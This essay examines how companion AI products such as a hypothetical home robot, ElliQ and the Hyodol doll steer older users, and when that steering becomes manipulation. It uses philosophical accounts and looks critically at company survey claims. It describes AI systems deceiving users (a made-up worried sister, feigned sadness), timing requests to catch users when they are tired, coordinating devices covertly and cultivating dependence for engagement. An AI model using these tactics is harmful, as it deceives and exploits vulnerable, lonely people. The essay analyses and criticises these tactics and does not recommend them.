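# How household and companion AI systems steer users for their own good

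## What separates a reminder from manipulation

Companion AI refers to chatbots, dolls and robots designed to keep up a continuing social relationship with the user. Many of these products give proactive prompts, which are suggestions or reminders that the machine offers unasked. They remind people to eat, drink, take their medicine, go out or phone a relative. Many such prompts are no more troubling than an alarm clock. Others influence people by means other than informing them, and philosophers disagree about which of those means amount to manipulation, particularly when the aim is kind.

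### One lunch, five pushes

A widower in his late seventies lives alone with a home robot, a smart speaker and a fridge with a screen in its door. He often skips lunch, and he has not called his sister for weeks. The robot's maker has programmed it to get him to eat lunch and call her. Suppose the company is right that he would be better off if he did. The robot could try to do this in five ways.

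1. The plain request. At half past twelve the robot tells him that he has eaten nothing since breakfast, and asks whether he would like lunch now and a call to his sister afterwards.
2. The timed request. The robot uses the same words but holds them back until the hour at which, on its records, he most often says yes. That is about five o'clock, when he is tired and low.
3. The sad robot. It tells him that it will be sad if he does not eat.
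4. The invented worry. It tells him that his sister is worried about him. She has said nothing of the kind.
5. The shared plan. The speaker plays a song that he and his sister used to dance to, the fridge shows a bowl of soup, and the robot asks after the family. One program directs all three devices, and nobody has told him so.

### The terms

The plain request is close to rational persuasion, which *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines as influencing someone by offering reasons they can think about and evaluate. The robot has given the widower a reason, and he can answer that he had a late breakfast. None of the five pushes is coercion, which the paper defines as constraining a person's options until the only rational course is the one the coercer intends. A fridge that stayed locked until he rang his sister would be closer to coercion.

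A nudge changes how a choice is presented so that people are more likely to pick one option, without removing the others or making them much harder to choose. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term, and their best-known example is a cafeteria that puts the healthier food at eye level. The timed request, the song and the picture of soup are all nudges. The sad robot fits less well, because he has grown fond of it and its apparent displeasure makes refusing at least a little unpleasant.

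Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, by words, appearance or omission. The invented worry is deception by words, and it is benevolent deception because the company means it to help him. The sad robot may be a second case. If nothing in the machine feels sadness, its claim to be sad is false, though it deceives him only if he believes it.

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. In *Robotic Nudges*, an article on robots that steer their owners, Borenstein and Arkin distinguish soft paternalism from hard. Soft paternalism prevents self-harm where the helper presumes that the person would have decided differently with more knowledge or a clearer mind. Hard paternalism goes against a voluntary choice, as a law does when it makes motorcyclists wear helmets. Whether a robot's steering is soft or hard depends more on why its owner acts as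 he does than on what the robot says. If he skips lunch because he loses track of time, steering him to the table is soft. If he stopped ringing his sister after a quarrel, and has thought it over, steering him to the telephone is hard, however gently the robot does it. A plain request that he can easily ignore hardly interferes with his choice at all. Borenstein and Arkin also point out that steering someone for another person's benefit is not paternalism, so the term does not apply to the call insofar as it is for the sister's sake.

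That leaves manipulation, which is roughly influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) lists ten tactics that people ordinarily call manipulation, including charm, nagging, guilt trips and sulking. It is hard to identify what they have in common, but three answers bear closely on the widower's case.

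### Influence that stays hidden

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what influenced them. They were thinking mainly of targeted advertising, but the definition applies fairly easily to an AI system in a kitchen.

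On Susser and colleagues' account, the invented worry is manipulation because deception is one way of keeping an influence hidden. In their example, which is close to the robot's lie, someone who wants a partner to clean the house falsely says that a mother is coming to visit. The partner then reasons well from a false premise. The shared plan is manipulation too, provided that it plays on some weakness of his, as the song surely does. He notices the song and the soup but not that one program chose them both. Susser and colleagues add that people stop noticing familiar devices out of habit, which makes it easy to hide an influence in an appliance.

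The timed request is harder to judge, because the widower hears every word of it but does not know why it comes at five o'clock. Susser and colleagues discuss a psychiatrist's advertisement shown to people the advertiser suspects are depressed, and only at the times of day when they probably feel worst. They condemn the tactic as manipulative even if the advertisement contains nothing false. A robot that waits until the widower feels lowest is doing much the same. But if it speaks at noon because that is when he forgets, it is correcting a weakness, and Susser and colleagues find nutrition labels acceptable for similar reasons.

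Choosing when to make a request can be wrong even though the robot has to speak at some moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a parallel point about nudges with the example of a man on a packed subway train who is bound to bump into somebody. He chooses to bump a rival for a job out of the closing door, so that the rival is late for his interview. Nobody would excuse him on the ground that some bumping was inevitable.

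The sad robot is a hard case for this account because it openly tells the widower that it will be sad if he does not eat. Susser and colleagues suspect that most open guilt trips are failed attempts at covert ones, and say that strictly a manipulator succeeds only while the target is unaware of the strategy. On their view, if the widower recognises the line as a way to get him to eat, the robot has not manipulated him, even if he eats. Many philosophers would disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a case from a 1986 book by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is intimidated and agrees, without believing that the drug is the best course. The doctor hides nothing, but Faden, Beauchamp and King still call this manipulation because he applies pressure that stops short of force.

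### Influence that pushes a mind off course

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulation without requiring secrecy. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's beliefs, desires or emotions further from the ideal than they already are. A person's beliefs should be true, and the ones they attend to should be relevant to the situation. Their desires should follow what they believe they have most reason to do. Their emotions should fit the facts and draw their attention to what is important.

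The sad robot clearly fails this test. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to dine. On Gretel's turn, Hansel sulks so that her sympathy will make her give his taste for Chinese food more weight than she should. The widower's lunch is more his own business than a dinner for two would be, so the robot's feelings should carry little weight in his decision. If the robot has no feelings, the widower's sympathy also rests on a false belief. The invented worry is a simpler case because it directly tries to give him a false belief.

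Timing a request to the widower's state is easier to justify for the telephone call than for the meal. Loneliness is a good reason to call his sister, so a prompt when he is lonely may bring his feelings closer to his reasons. Tiredness, however, doesn't give him a reason to eat soup. Noggle describes how Jack reminds his partner Jill of possible lay-offs at her firm because anxiety will make her easier to bully over where they spend the holidays. A robot that picks five o'clock because the widower is by then too tired to argue also relies on a feeling that is irrelevant to the decision. The parallel is imperfect, since Jack causes the anxiety and the robot only waits for the fatigue.

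Whether the shared plan is manipulative depends on how the devices affect his thinking. A picture of soup at lunchtime draws his attention to something relevant. But if he takes the song, the picture and the question about the family as separate signs that he ought to ring home, he is treating one program's prompting as three independent pieces of evidence. Noggle counts the deliberate omission of relevant information as manipulation, so on his account the concealment also matters here, but only because it distorts the man's judgement.

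In his later work (2025), summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle argues that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and that giving in to pressure against one's own better judgement counts as a mistake. By this definition, a person can be manipulated without being deceived. An example is a widower who knows that the sadness is a recording and thinks it best not to eat yet, but eats anyway to make it stop.

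### Influence that is careless about reasons

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation need not be hidden. He borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York, her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels out of guilt, though her father has hidden nothing. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to stay hidden, it would stop being manipulation once the victim happened to discover it, and the victim might seem to be at fault for not discovering it. This objection is especially strong when users are old or confused, because they would have to do the detecting.

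Klenk defines manipulation by carelessness rather than secrecy. On this account, a person acts manipulatively if he uses a method to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method reveals to them any reasons there are to do so. Klenk later calls this indifference, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "careless" suggested laziness, whereas the typical manipulator is a clever schemer.

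The test therefore depends on why the company chose its method. The sad robot fails if the company chose its line because it works, without asking whether it would show the widower any reason he has to eat. The invented worry also fails, because a made-up reason doesn't show him a real one. The timed request fails if the company set the hour by his acceptance rate alone, and passes if it chose an hour when he can take in the point. Klenk disagrees with Susser and colleagues about the shared plan. If the designers picked each element because it would show the widower a real reason to eat or to call, the plan would pass, whether or not it was secret.

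More surprisingly, even a plain request can be manipulative under Klenk's definition. He gives the example of reminders from the meditation app Headspace. They are not manipulative if the designers send them to show people a reason to pause, but they are if the designers send them to raise engagement, which is how often and how long people use a product. The wording may be the same in both cases. Two robots could say the same sentence at half past twelve, one as an honest reminder and the other as manipulation, and the widower couldn't tell which he owned. Klenk accepts that his definition is broad, though some readers will think it too broad. He allows that very many ordinary sales count as manipulative in his sense, and he suspects that such influence is often permissible, as when parents steer small children.

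Klenk also doubted that machines could aim at revealing reasons, because most AI systems could not grasp causes. That argument is now dated, since a present-day chatbot can explain quite well why a frail man should not skip meals. But Klenk's definition depends on why the makers had the machine speak, which its ability to explain does not establish.

### Why a kind aim does not settle the matter

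The company means well, but under all of these accounts it could still be manipulating the user. Susser and colleagues argue that a paternalist who secretly gets someone to eat better and exercise makes him healthier but also harms him, because he no longer understands why he acts as he does. They say this holds even when the manipulator is leading him towards a goal he chose himself. For Noggle, a false belief is still false if it leads someone to eat a hot meal. Klenk counts well-meaning designers of nudges as manipulators because they care about a person's reasons but not about whether their method reveals those reasons.

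In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock dispute the harm that Susser and colleagues describe. They argue that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy has to show evidence of it. Calling an act manipulative also doesn't prove that it is wrong. Susser and colleagues allow that a large enough benefit can outweigh the harm, as when manipulation is the only way to save a life, though they expect such cases to be rare. One skipped lunch is far from a threat to life, but a month of skipped lunches may be close to one for a frail man.

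The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a closer parallel, in which Irving manipulates Tonya into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner when she is tempted to go back. He plausibly did right on balance, though it plausibly would have been better to find another way. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the same entry discusses, is more lenient, arguing that manipulation is not typically bad because people constantly use non-rational influence to put one another at ease. By that standard, the sad robot might be no worse than a host who begs a guest to take a second helping.

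Manipulation also raises a problem unrelated to dignity. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) includes the argument that manipulation replaces the choice of the person whose life is at stake with that of an outsider, who is likely to lack critical information. For example, the robot has counted the weeks since the last call but may have no record of the quarrel.

Endorsement could change the verdict, meaning the user's informed approval of both the goal and the method of the influence. Suppose the widower had told the robot, in a good week, to ask him at five because he never refuses then. The timing would no longer be hidden from him, and he would have supplied the reason for it himself. Approving of lunch in general is not enough, because it doesn't cover the method.

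### What a companion adds to an ordinary nudge

A cafeteria shelf presents the same food in the same order to everybody, but a companion AI can remember each user and adapt what it says and when it says it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells a chatbot that he feels alone and has nobody to talk to. If the chatbot has a hidden instruction to make him dependent, it might present itself as the one place he can turn to and cite his introversion as the reason. With a kinder instruction, it could give him support that leaves him more independent.

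Affection gives a robot another way to influence its owner. Borenstein and Arkin cite some evidence that people are more likely to comply when a robot shows emotion with its request. A robot can also show disapproval by crossing its arms or tilting its head, without giving its owner an argument to answer. Borenstein and Arkin also observe that familiarity changes what is acceptable. A parent may offer a child a reward for behaving well, for example, while a stranger generally may not. The makers of companion robots are trying to build a bond that moves the robot from the stranger's position towards the parent's.

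A customer can leave the cafeteria, but the robot is always in the widower's home. If he turns down a request at noon, the robot can repeat it at one and again at five, by which time it has become nagging. Borenstein and Arkin think a robot's body gives it a stronger presence than an app, and so probably a more lasting influence on behaviour. They also see one advantage over human company, which is that a designer can control what a robot does more precisely than one person can control another, and can let the owner decide which kinds of prompting to permit.

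## ElliQ, a robot that suggests walks, water and phone calls

ElliQ is a talking robot for older people who live alone. The Israeli company Intuition Robotics makes it, and several American states give it away. It suggests walks, glasses of water, breathing exercises and calls to relatives without being asked, so it is a real counterpart of the widower's robot.

### The device and its users

The robot looks like a desk lamp and is about the same size. Its head has no face, but it lights up and swivels towards the user, and a touch screen stands beside it. It cannot move around the home. Commercial sales began in 2022. Subscriptions start at $40 a month, plus a $250 initiation fee (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Forget Gen Z*, 2026). According to Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026), thousands of American homes now have one. Broadbent, Loveys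 and colleagues report in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (2024) that it best suits people who live alone and do not think of themselves as socially active.

New York's Office for the Aging began a pilot of ElliQ in 2022. Fry (2023), in *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years*, reported that the office had delivered just over 300 robots and planned to deploy 834. Its average client is an 83-year-old woman with a low income and between four and ten chronic conditions. The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024) reported that the office had handed out roughly 900 by July 2024 and that the programme had become a regular item in the state budget. It cost about $700,000 a year, or a little under $800 a robot. Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026) cites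 the Associated Press for a lower count, roughly 750 deployed out of about 900. The lower figure may include only robots in use, or it may be older than the article.

Washington State started smaller, with a pilot that gave 20 older people on the rural Pacific coast the robot free for a year, according to OPB's *Would you leave grandma with a companion robot?* (2023). In March 2026 Intuition Robotics announced that Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, would pay for ElliQ across the state. The coverage is for people who receive long-term care at home under either of two Medicaid programmes, including adults with physical, intellectual or developmental disabilities. Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ* reports that the state has not capped the number of people who can receive the robot.

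### How the robot comes to suggest a phone call

Intuition Robotics' *Proactivity 101* (2019) explains the company's method, using a call to the family as one example. If a woman tells the robot that she would like to stay in closer touch with her relatives, that becomes a goal. Over the following weeks, the robot also asks about her interests and learns her daily routine.

ElliQ uses its camera and microphone to sense what is happening in the room. If the user has friends over or is busy, it stays quiet. When the user walks in alone, it may turn slightly towards them to show that it is available. Broadbent and colleagues add that the software takes into account the user's past behaviour, the time and circumstances of the day, and an estimate of the user's mood from sentiment analysis.

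If a user has not spoken to a relative for a while, ElliQ's software chooses when to suggest getting in touch and how to word the suggestion. The robot may offer to place a video call, or it may suggest something less demanding, such as texting a sticker to show the relative that the user is thinking of them. The tone varies by user, because some people like a blunt, slightly cheeky request and others prefer a gentler lead-in.

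A user can accept, decline or ignore ElliQ's suggestions. The software learns from the response and adjusts how often, when and how it speaks. Users accepted 60% of the robot's suggestions, according to figures reported by McKnight's Senior Living. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, sometimes tells his robot to leave him alone for a while.

According to Intuition Robotics, this adjustment depends on how the user responds to the request and how well the activity serves her goal. She may agree to an activity that doesn't help her. The robot can register her answer immediately, but it has much less evidence of whether a call did her any good, or whether she had rung her son from another telephone an hour earlier. Outsiders cannot tell which signal counts for more. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through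 foundation models* notes that the learning process is unclear because the software is proprietary. How Klenk's test applies to the robot depends on which signal counts for more, because designers who tune a prompt only to get a yes ignore whether it shows her a reason.

The mood estimate raises the same difficulty as the widower's five o'clock request. ElliQ could use it to suggest a call when one would do her good, or to suggest exercises when she is too low to refuse. The company's description does not distinguish between these uses.

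### Who sets the goals

In an early press report, the Concord Monitor described seven goals a user could choose from, such as learning something new every day, being more active or talking to family more often. The company set one goal itself, that the user would develop a "positive affinity" for the robot.

Relatives and clinicians now propose goals as well. Oitzman and Demaitre (2026), in *Negotiating independence*, report the company's assurance that the robot adopts these goals only if the user consents. Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026), in *Building a companion*, a preprint from the Hastings Center for Bioethics, describe the same rule for goals that a caregiver suggests. But they write that if a user connects the robot to healthcare professionals, those professionals set some of the goals, such as medication instructions and appointment reminders. By connecting them, the user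 gives general permission rather than deciding on each goal.

Health insurers also have an interest in ElliQ. Fierce Healthcare reports that the robot can screen users for depression and anxiety with questionnaires, and can help close gaps in care that lower health plans' scores on standard quality measures. Dor Skuler, the company's chief executive, said it had needed to change its story from how ElliQ helps older adults to how it helps a health plan. A reminder to book a check-up may well help both. But so far as the reminder serves the insurer, it is not paternalism in Borenstein and Arkin's sense, and a user who hears only that the check-up is good for her doesn't know that her insurer also benefits.

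The consent step is a real safeguard that the widower's robot lacked. A son who wants his mother to walk every day has to get her agreement, and she can refuse the robot more easily than she could refuse him. But users endorse only the goal at this step. A woman who agrees to ring her family more often has not thereby approved software that estimates her mood and uses it to choose when to prompt her. Some of the adults with intellectual disabilities who now qualify in Washington may also say yes to a friendly voice without understanding what they have agreed to.

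### Is being liked part of helping?

Skuler told the Concord Monitor that positive affinity meant "we don't annoy you to the point you unplug us." On that reading, all the other goals depend on the company's own, because an unplugged robot can't remind anyone to drink. A visiting nurse also has to stay on good enough terms with her patients for them to open the door, and nobody suspects her of a separate agenda. The company's goal may even protect users, because it discourages nagging.

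However, the company also makes more money if people like the robot, because fond users keep paying the subscription, and states and insurers are more likely to renew a programme that its users enjoy. Fondness may also make the suggestions more effective. In *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship* (Demaitre, 2024), the health psychologist Elizabeth Broadbent describes research that compared a robot with a tablet computer for relaxation and physical exercises. People randomly assigned to the robot were more likely to follow the instructions, although the content was the same.

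A robot designed to help and a robot designed to be liked would do the same things most of the time. They would act differently with a user who hates hearing about a pill she needs, since the first would mention it and the second would drop the subject. They would also act differently with a user who joins a choir, makes friends and hardly speaks to the robot any more. A company that sought her affinity for the robot only as a means to her goals would count that as a success.

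The company now seeks, or at least claims, much more affection from users than a robot needs to avoid being unplugged. Oitzman and Demaitre relay its view that users come to see the device as something between a therapist and a spouse. Broadbent and colleagues, who include Skuler, write that "trust" between user and robot can be classified by the frequency, variety, consistency and depth of the user's interactions with it. That is close to a definition of engagement, and a person may use a machine constantly without trusting it or trust one she seldom uses. Dorothy Elicati, an 84-year-old widow, told Fry that she loved her ElliQ, yet she keeps very personal matters from it because she does not quite trust a listening device.

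ElliQ therefore needs enough affinity with the user that she is content to keep it switched on, since otherwise it cannot help her. Building more affinity than that serves the company's own interest, and there is no obvious reason why she should be able to refuse her daughter's goal but not the company's.

### The code of ethics and 45 contacts a day

The company's published code of ethics, which Berlinger and colleagues reproduce in full, does not mention affinity as a goal. The code began in 2016 as the founder's principles for a product that did not yet exist. It now has six principles, including one on user wellbeing that the company added in 2026.

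That principle is unusually explicit about steering. It requires that the AI's power to "promote and drive human behavior change" always serve the user's wellbeing and quality of life. It also states that the user's wishes should govern this steering "when possible", because users often trust and follow recommendations they did not ask for.

The code's introduction has the user's wishes guide all interactions and decisions, whereas the principle has the AI always act in the user's best interest and follow her wishes when it can. Suppose she tells the robot to stop bringing up her sister, but the software has reason to think she would be happier if they talked. The robot would drop the subject under the introduction but could carry on under the principle, which would be hard paternalism if she had thought the matter through. A kinder reading is that the qualification about her wishes covers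 emergencies and new users whose wishes the robot does not yet know. Berlinger and colleagues point out that the user can decline any suggestion and that the robot learns what she would rather not do. Their commentary on the principle does not discuss when following her wishes would be impossible.

Other principles limit how the company may use the relationship. It promises never to exploit the user's trust to upsell products and services, and describes the companionship as free of commercial interests and ulterior motives. The ban on upselling is clear and fairly easy to check, but the broader promise is harder to reconcile with features that the company sells to insurers by citing their financial return. Under the heading "Human Connection First", the company also promises to support relationships between people instead of replacing them, to create opportunities for the user to see or speak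 to others, and to limit how often the robot starts an interaction each day.

The code does not give a number for that limit, but in January 2026 Skuler gave Oitzman and Demaitre a related figure. He said the best healthcare providers take pride in contacting their patients once a month, and "We do it 45 times a day." That is about one contact every 21 minutes over sixteen waking hours. Other figures are roughly similar. New York's users averaged 33.6 interactions a day in 2023, according to Fry, and Fierce Healthcare reports 60 a day for the Washington pilot.

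An outsider has no way of telling whether the company keeps its own rule. The rule limits only the contacts the robot starts and sets no number, while the published totals don't separate those contacts from the ones users start. Broadbent and colleagues write that the robot prompts people to talk or do something "several times a day", so users may begin most of the exchanges, or the company may count one conversation as many contacts. Even several prompts a day surprised or annoyed some users.

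In the Washington figures, participants averaged 145 health-related and 130 wellness-related activities a year, or about five a week, compared with roughly 420 interactions a week. The two counts may use different units. If they are comparable, most of what passes between robot and user is conversation and entertainment, with walks and exercises a small part. Many users would be happy with that, but the case for 45 contacts a day would then rest mainly on company and only secondarily on health.

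Berlinger and colleagues take the principle on human connection to mean that it is ethically unsound for metrics and marketing to put interaction with an AI ahead of interaction with people. Skuler, one of the paper's seven authors, had been advertising the robot seven months earlier by citing its number of contacts per day. Another author, Gili Ilan, is the company's product lead. The preprint declares both interests and states that two of its authors wrote or contributed to the documents it analyses. Because it is a close reading of those documents and includes no observation of robots in people's homes, it is good evidence of how the company wants its robot to behave but hardly any evidence of the robot's actual behaviour.

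### What users tell the company

The best-known claim for ElliQ is that it reduced loneliness in New York by 95%. The Altamont Enterprise's *State lauds use of ‘empathetic’ robots in care of elderly* reported this when the state published its results in August 2023. Fry instead reports that 95% of users had some reduction in loneliness, while The Star reports that 95% called the robot helpful in reducing loneliness and improving well-being. These are three separate claims. If nearly all users felt only slightly less lonely, Fry's version would be true even though loneliness had fallen by far less than 95%.

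Broadbent and colleagues reported on a small sample of 107 older adults who had kept the robot for at least 30 days, at a time when New York had delivered around 300. The sample excluded people who gave the robot back in the first month, who are the most likely to have disliked it. The study also had no comparison group.

The survey that Broadbent and colleagues describe in detail used a questionnaire called CoBot-I-7. Its seven short questions cover loneliness, health, thinking, mood and quality of life. The company offered it to 278 users across 15 programmes in the United States and Canada, and 173 answered. Of these, 80% agreed or strongly agreed that the robot's presence made them less lonely, and 56% that it helped them connect with other people. On quality of life, 74% answered "better" or "very much better".

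The results are still informative, because even if none of the 105 people who didn't answer felt less lonely, about half of all those approached did. But the people who answered had used the robot on more days, which probably inflates the percentages. The robot also asked the questions itself, and a lonely person may find it rude to tell a companion that it hasn't made them less lonely.

Intuition Robotics' *The Results Are In* (2023) gives a more favourable summary of the same 173 answers than the paper does, saying that ElliQ "reduced loneliness for 95.9% of respondents". The most likely explanation for the gap between 80% and 95.9% is that the company also counted milder forms of agreement. That would match the figures for quality of life, where including the answer "somewhat better" raises the total from 74% to 90%. The company also calls its respondents "a randomized group of users",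 and Demaitre attributes to Broadbent the remark that the study had randomised controls, but the published paper has none. Showing what the robot does would require deciding at random who gets one, not just whom to ask. In the same interview, Broadbent says that the company mainly ran the study itself and that a randomised trial would be the next step.

Later figures add little. In January 2026, Oitzman and Demaitre reported a company survey in which 93% of users said that ElliQ helped reduce their loneliness, 96% that it improved their health and wellness, and 85% that they felt more connected to the outside world. Oitzman and Demaitre don't give the sample size or explain how the company chose the respondents. In the Washington pilot, 95% of participants reported reduced loneliness, while 43% reported feeling safer, less lonely and less anxious because of the robot's presence and its links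 to family, friends and services. Much of the difference between these two figures must come from the wording of the questions.

A survey without a control group cannot show how the same people would have fared without a robot. When Elicati spoke to Fry, she had been a widow for under a year and had spent four months of that time with ElliQ. She seriously wonders whether she could have got through those months without it. She may have needed it, but the first months of grief are often the worst, and many widows improve without a robot. People also tend to sign up for help when they feel worst, so new users will usually be doing better some months later, whatever help they received. The visits, the technical support and the novelty of being in a pilot may help too.

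Marie Defrancesco, aged 82, told Fry that she had been inconsolably lonely since her sister died six years before. Friends, a home health worker and a robotic dog had not ended her loneliness, but she felt that ElliQ did. After six years, it seems unlikely to have ended on its own. But one case can't establish how often this happens, and the company and the state have good reason to put their happiest users forward.

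### Trials with a comparison group

Baycrest's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness* (NCT03972787), a randomised trial of ElliQ, enrolled people aged 70 or over who lived alone and used little technology. One group was to have the robot for eight weeks while the other waited, and then the waiting group would get it. Questionnaires before and after each period would measure loneliness, mood and quality of life. A later questionnaire could also show whether any benefit lasted after the first group gave the robot back.

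A controlled trial was the right design for the question. The registry entry lists the trial as completed, with 54 of a planned 100 participants, but it contains no results, and none seem to have been published elsewhere. The missing results are not evidence that the robot failed, and a trial of about half the intended size might have been too small to show whether it worked. ElliQ's publicity has relied on surveys for years, while the outcome of its only controlled trial remains unknown.

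A new study will not fill that gap. Researchers at the University of Texas Medical Branch are recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with ElliQ for about eight weeks, according to *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026). They want to learn how people use the robot and what doesn't fit into their day. The lead investigator, Melissa Morrow, says that a robot which doesn't suit someone's life "is a finding too", so participants should answer more frankly than they would if the robot gave them a questionnaire. However, the announcement does not mention a control group, and it presents the company's 95% figure as showing that ElliQ is effective.

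Randomised trials of companion robots in ordinary homes are feasible. Murayama and Takase carried one out in 2025 with a different robot among older people living in the community in Japan, and combined it with a qualitative analysis (*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*). They did this partly because most earlier studies of robots and loneliness had taken place in care facilities in Western countries. ElliQ's users are Western, but like the trial's participants they live at home, and findings from care facilities, where staff and neighbours are close by, may not apply to someone living alone.

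*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* covers both positive and null findings for other companion robots. In the more encouraging of the controlled studies it describes, researchers allocated 60 older adults who lived alone to a care robot or a control group, 30 in each. Changes in loneliness, social isolation and depression over two months differed significantly between the groups. This makes a real effect of ElliQ on loneliness quite plausible, but the study tested a different robot in a different programme, so it can't show that ElliQ works, and it doesn't support a figure like 95%.

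### Whether anyone phones the family

ElliQ's suggestion to ring a relative is meant to get the user talking to that relative, but none of the published results measure whether it does. The surveys asked people whether the robot helped them connect with others or whether they felt more connected, and a person may feel more connected because a robot talks to her all day. Nobody has reported how many calls, visits or outings users had before and after the robot arrived.

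Thalia Porteny, an ethicist at Columbia University, told The Star that in the worst case, people with the robot would no longer even want to see their friends. Demaitre takes the 56% who felt that ElliQ helped them connect as a sign that robots can bring people together instead of replacing human contact. But the same person can make an extra video call and skip the lunch club. The 56% is also well below the 80% who felt less lonely with the robot. By users' own accounts, ElliQ is better at keeping them company than at connecting them with other people, although the code puts human connection first.

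The Baycrest trial might have helped here, since it planned to measure social isolation and interview relatives about the user's social life. The robot's records could also help, because it places video calls and could count them. But the records would miss ordinary telephone calls and visits in person, so if a user moved a weekly call from the telephone to the robot, it would look like a new call. A fair test would use interviews with relatives or users' diaries to compare people who have the robot with people still waiting for it.

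## Hyodol, a doll that asks older people to eat

Hyodol is a talking cloth doll that South Korean welfare offices give to older people who live alone. It looks and speaks like a grandchild of about seven, whereas ElliQ does not pose as a person. Hyodol reminds people to eat, drink water, take their medicine and go outside, and it tells them that it loves them.

### A grandchild from the welfare office

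The doll is 20 inches tall and soft enough to cuddle, according to *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot*. It has touch sensors under the cloth, a microphone and a motion detector, so it can speak first when someone gets up or comes home. Its maker, also called Hyodol, says that about 14,500 dolls are in use in South Korea. That figure, from The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly*, a 2026 AFP report, includes privately owned dolls and those in nursing homes. 구 (2026), in *7살 손주 ‘효돌이’로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통*, an interview with the company's head, Kim Ji-hee, gives only about 500 dolls across 185 local governments. That can hardly be the total, because Kim had already counted some 3,000 dolls in 50 local governments by 2021, in *AI Companion Robot Hyodol Caring for Elderly Living Alone*.

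The government wants public insurance to cover AI care robots as welfare equipment. 이데일리's *유예 없이 높인 인증 문턱…돌봄로봇 보급 난항* (2026) reports that the plan faces difficulties because the National Health Insurance Service tightened its certification rules, and that manufacturers say they had too little time to adapt.

Every day the doll asks about mood, pain, meals, medicine and sleep. Relatives and welfare workers can follow the answers on an app, and the company says users consent to this beforehand.

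### One reminder in four parts

The reporter Kim describes the morning of a 73-year-old woman in the city of Asan. After breakfast, the doll calls her "Grandmother" and asks her to take her medicine and to hold its hand tightly once she has taken it. When she squeezes the hand, the doll says "Well done."

Only the request gives her information. She learns from it that a pill is due, much as she would from an alarm clock, and she can check this against her prescription.

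The form of address is harder to classify. Koreans often call any older woman "grandmother", so the word doesn't necessarily imply kinship. It comes much closer to implying kinship when a doll with a child's face says it in a child's voice.

Squeezing the hand lets the doll log the dose, although this only shows that somebody squeezed the hand. The squeeze also ends the task with a moment of physical closeness, and a woman who skips her pill either goes without that closeness or has to lie to a childlike doll to get it. The same hand works as an alarm. Smart City Korea's *Delivered AI companion robot (Hyodol) to households living alone in Jangam-dong, Uijeongbu-si* explains that holding it for more than three seconds in an emergency sends a message to a guardian or an official.

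The praise works as a reward rather than as information, because she already knows that she has taken the pill. Kim Ji-hee argues that older people lose confidence after small failures, so responding warmly to even one success helps. In *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, the psychiatric researchers Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) link the doll's routines to behavioural activation, a treatment for depression that monitors and reinforces healthy habits. Nurses praise patients for the same reason, and few people would call that manipulation. But praise from a doll that plays a seven-year-old is a little odd, and some adults will find it demeaning.

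### How family duty carries the request

In the linguistic study *AI Robots and Dolls for Elderly Care*, Jung and Kim (2026) trace the doll's design to *hyo*, the Korean ideal of devotion to one's elders. One of their examples of its speech combines what sounds like worry with a reminder: "You haven't eaten yet, right? Don't forget your meal!" Jung and Kim argue that this mixture makes people more likely to comply, because eating then feels less like an obligation and more like a response to gentle encouragement. That is plausible, but they did not measure compliance. They quote seven users from an earlier study by Song, all of whom lived alone and had kept the doll for at least five months.

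Under *hyo*, the duty falls on the younger person. A grandchild who nags a grandmother about lunch is doing what a good grandchild should, so the doll can nag in a way that people might not tolerate from a fridge. Asking whether someone has eaten is also an everyday Korean greeting, so to that extent the doll's wording is ordinary good manners.

The user's habit of looking after children influences her more strongly. Kim Ji-hee told AFP, in a report The Star republished, that the company deliberately made the character dependent on its user. She explained that many older Koreans worked all their lives to provide for their families and feel empty once nobody needs them. The doll therefore asks the user to pat its head and share her snacks, although it cannot eat them.

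In one of the first scripts Kim Ji-hee wrote, the doll greets a user who has just come home: "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day." It then asks to come along next time. Kim wanted this to be the warmest welcome in the world, but it is also a mild reproach for going out, from a product that is supposed to get people out of the house. One of Song's interviewees, a 69-year-old widow, felt uneasy about leaving the doll behind because it seemed to want to come with her. By Noggle's standard, which asks whether an emotion fits the facts, her unease is a mistake because nobody was waiting for her. The doll's apparent worry about lunch may mislead her too, but it at least prompts her to eat, which she has reason to do.

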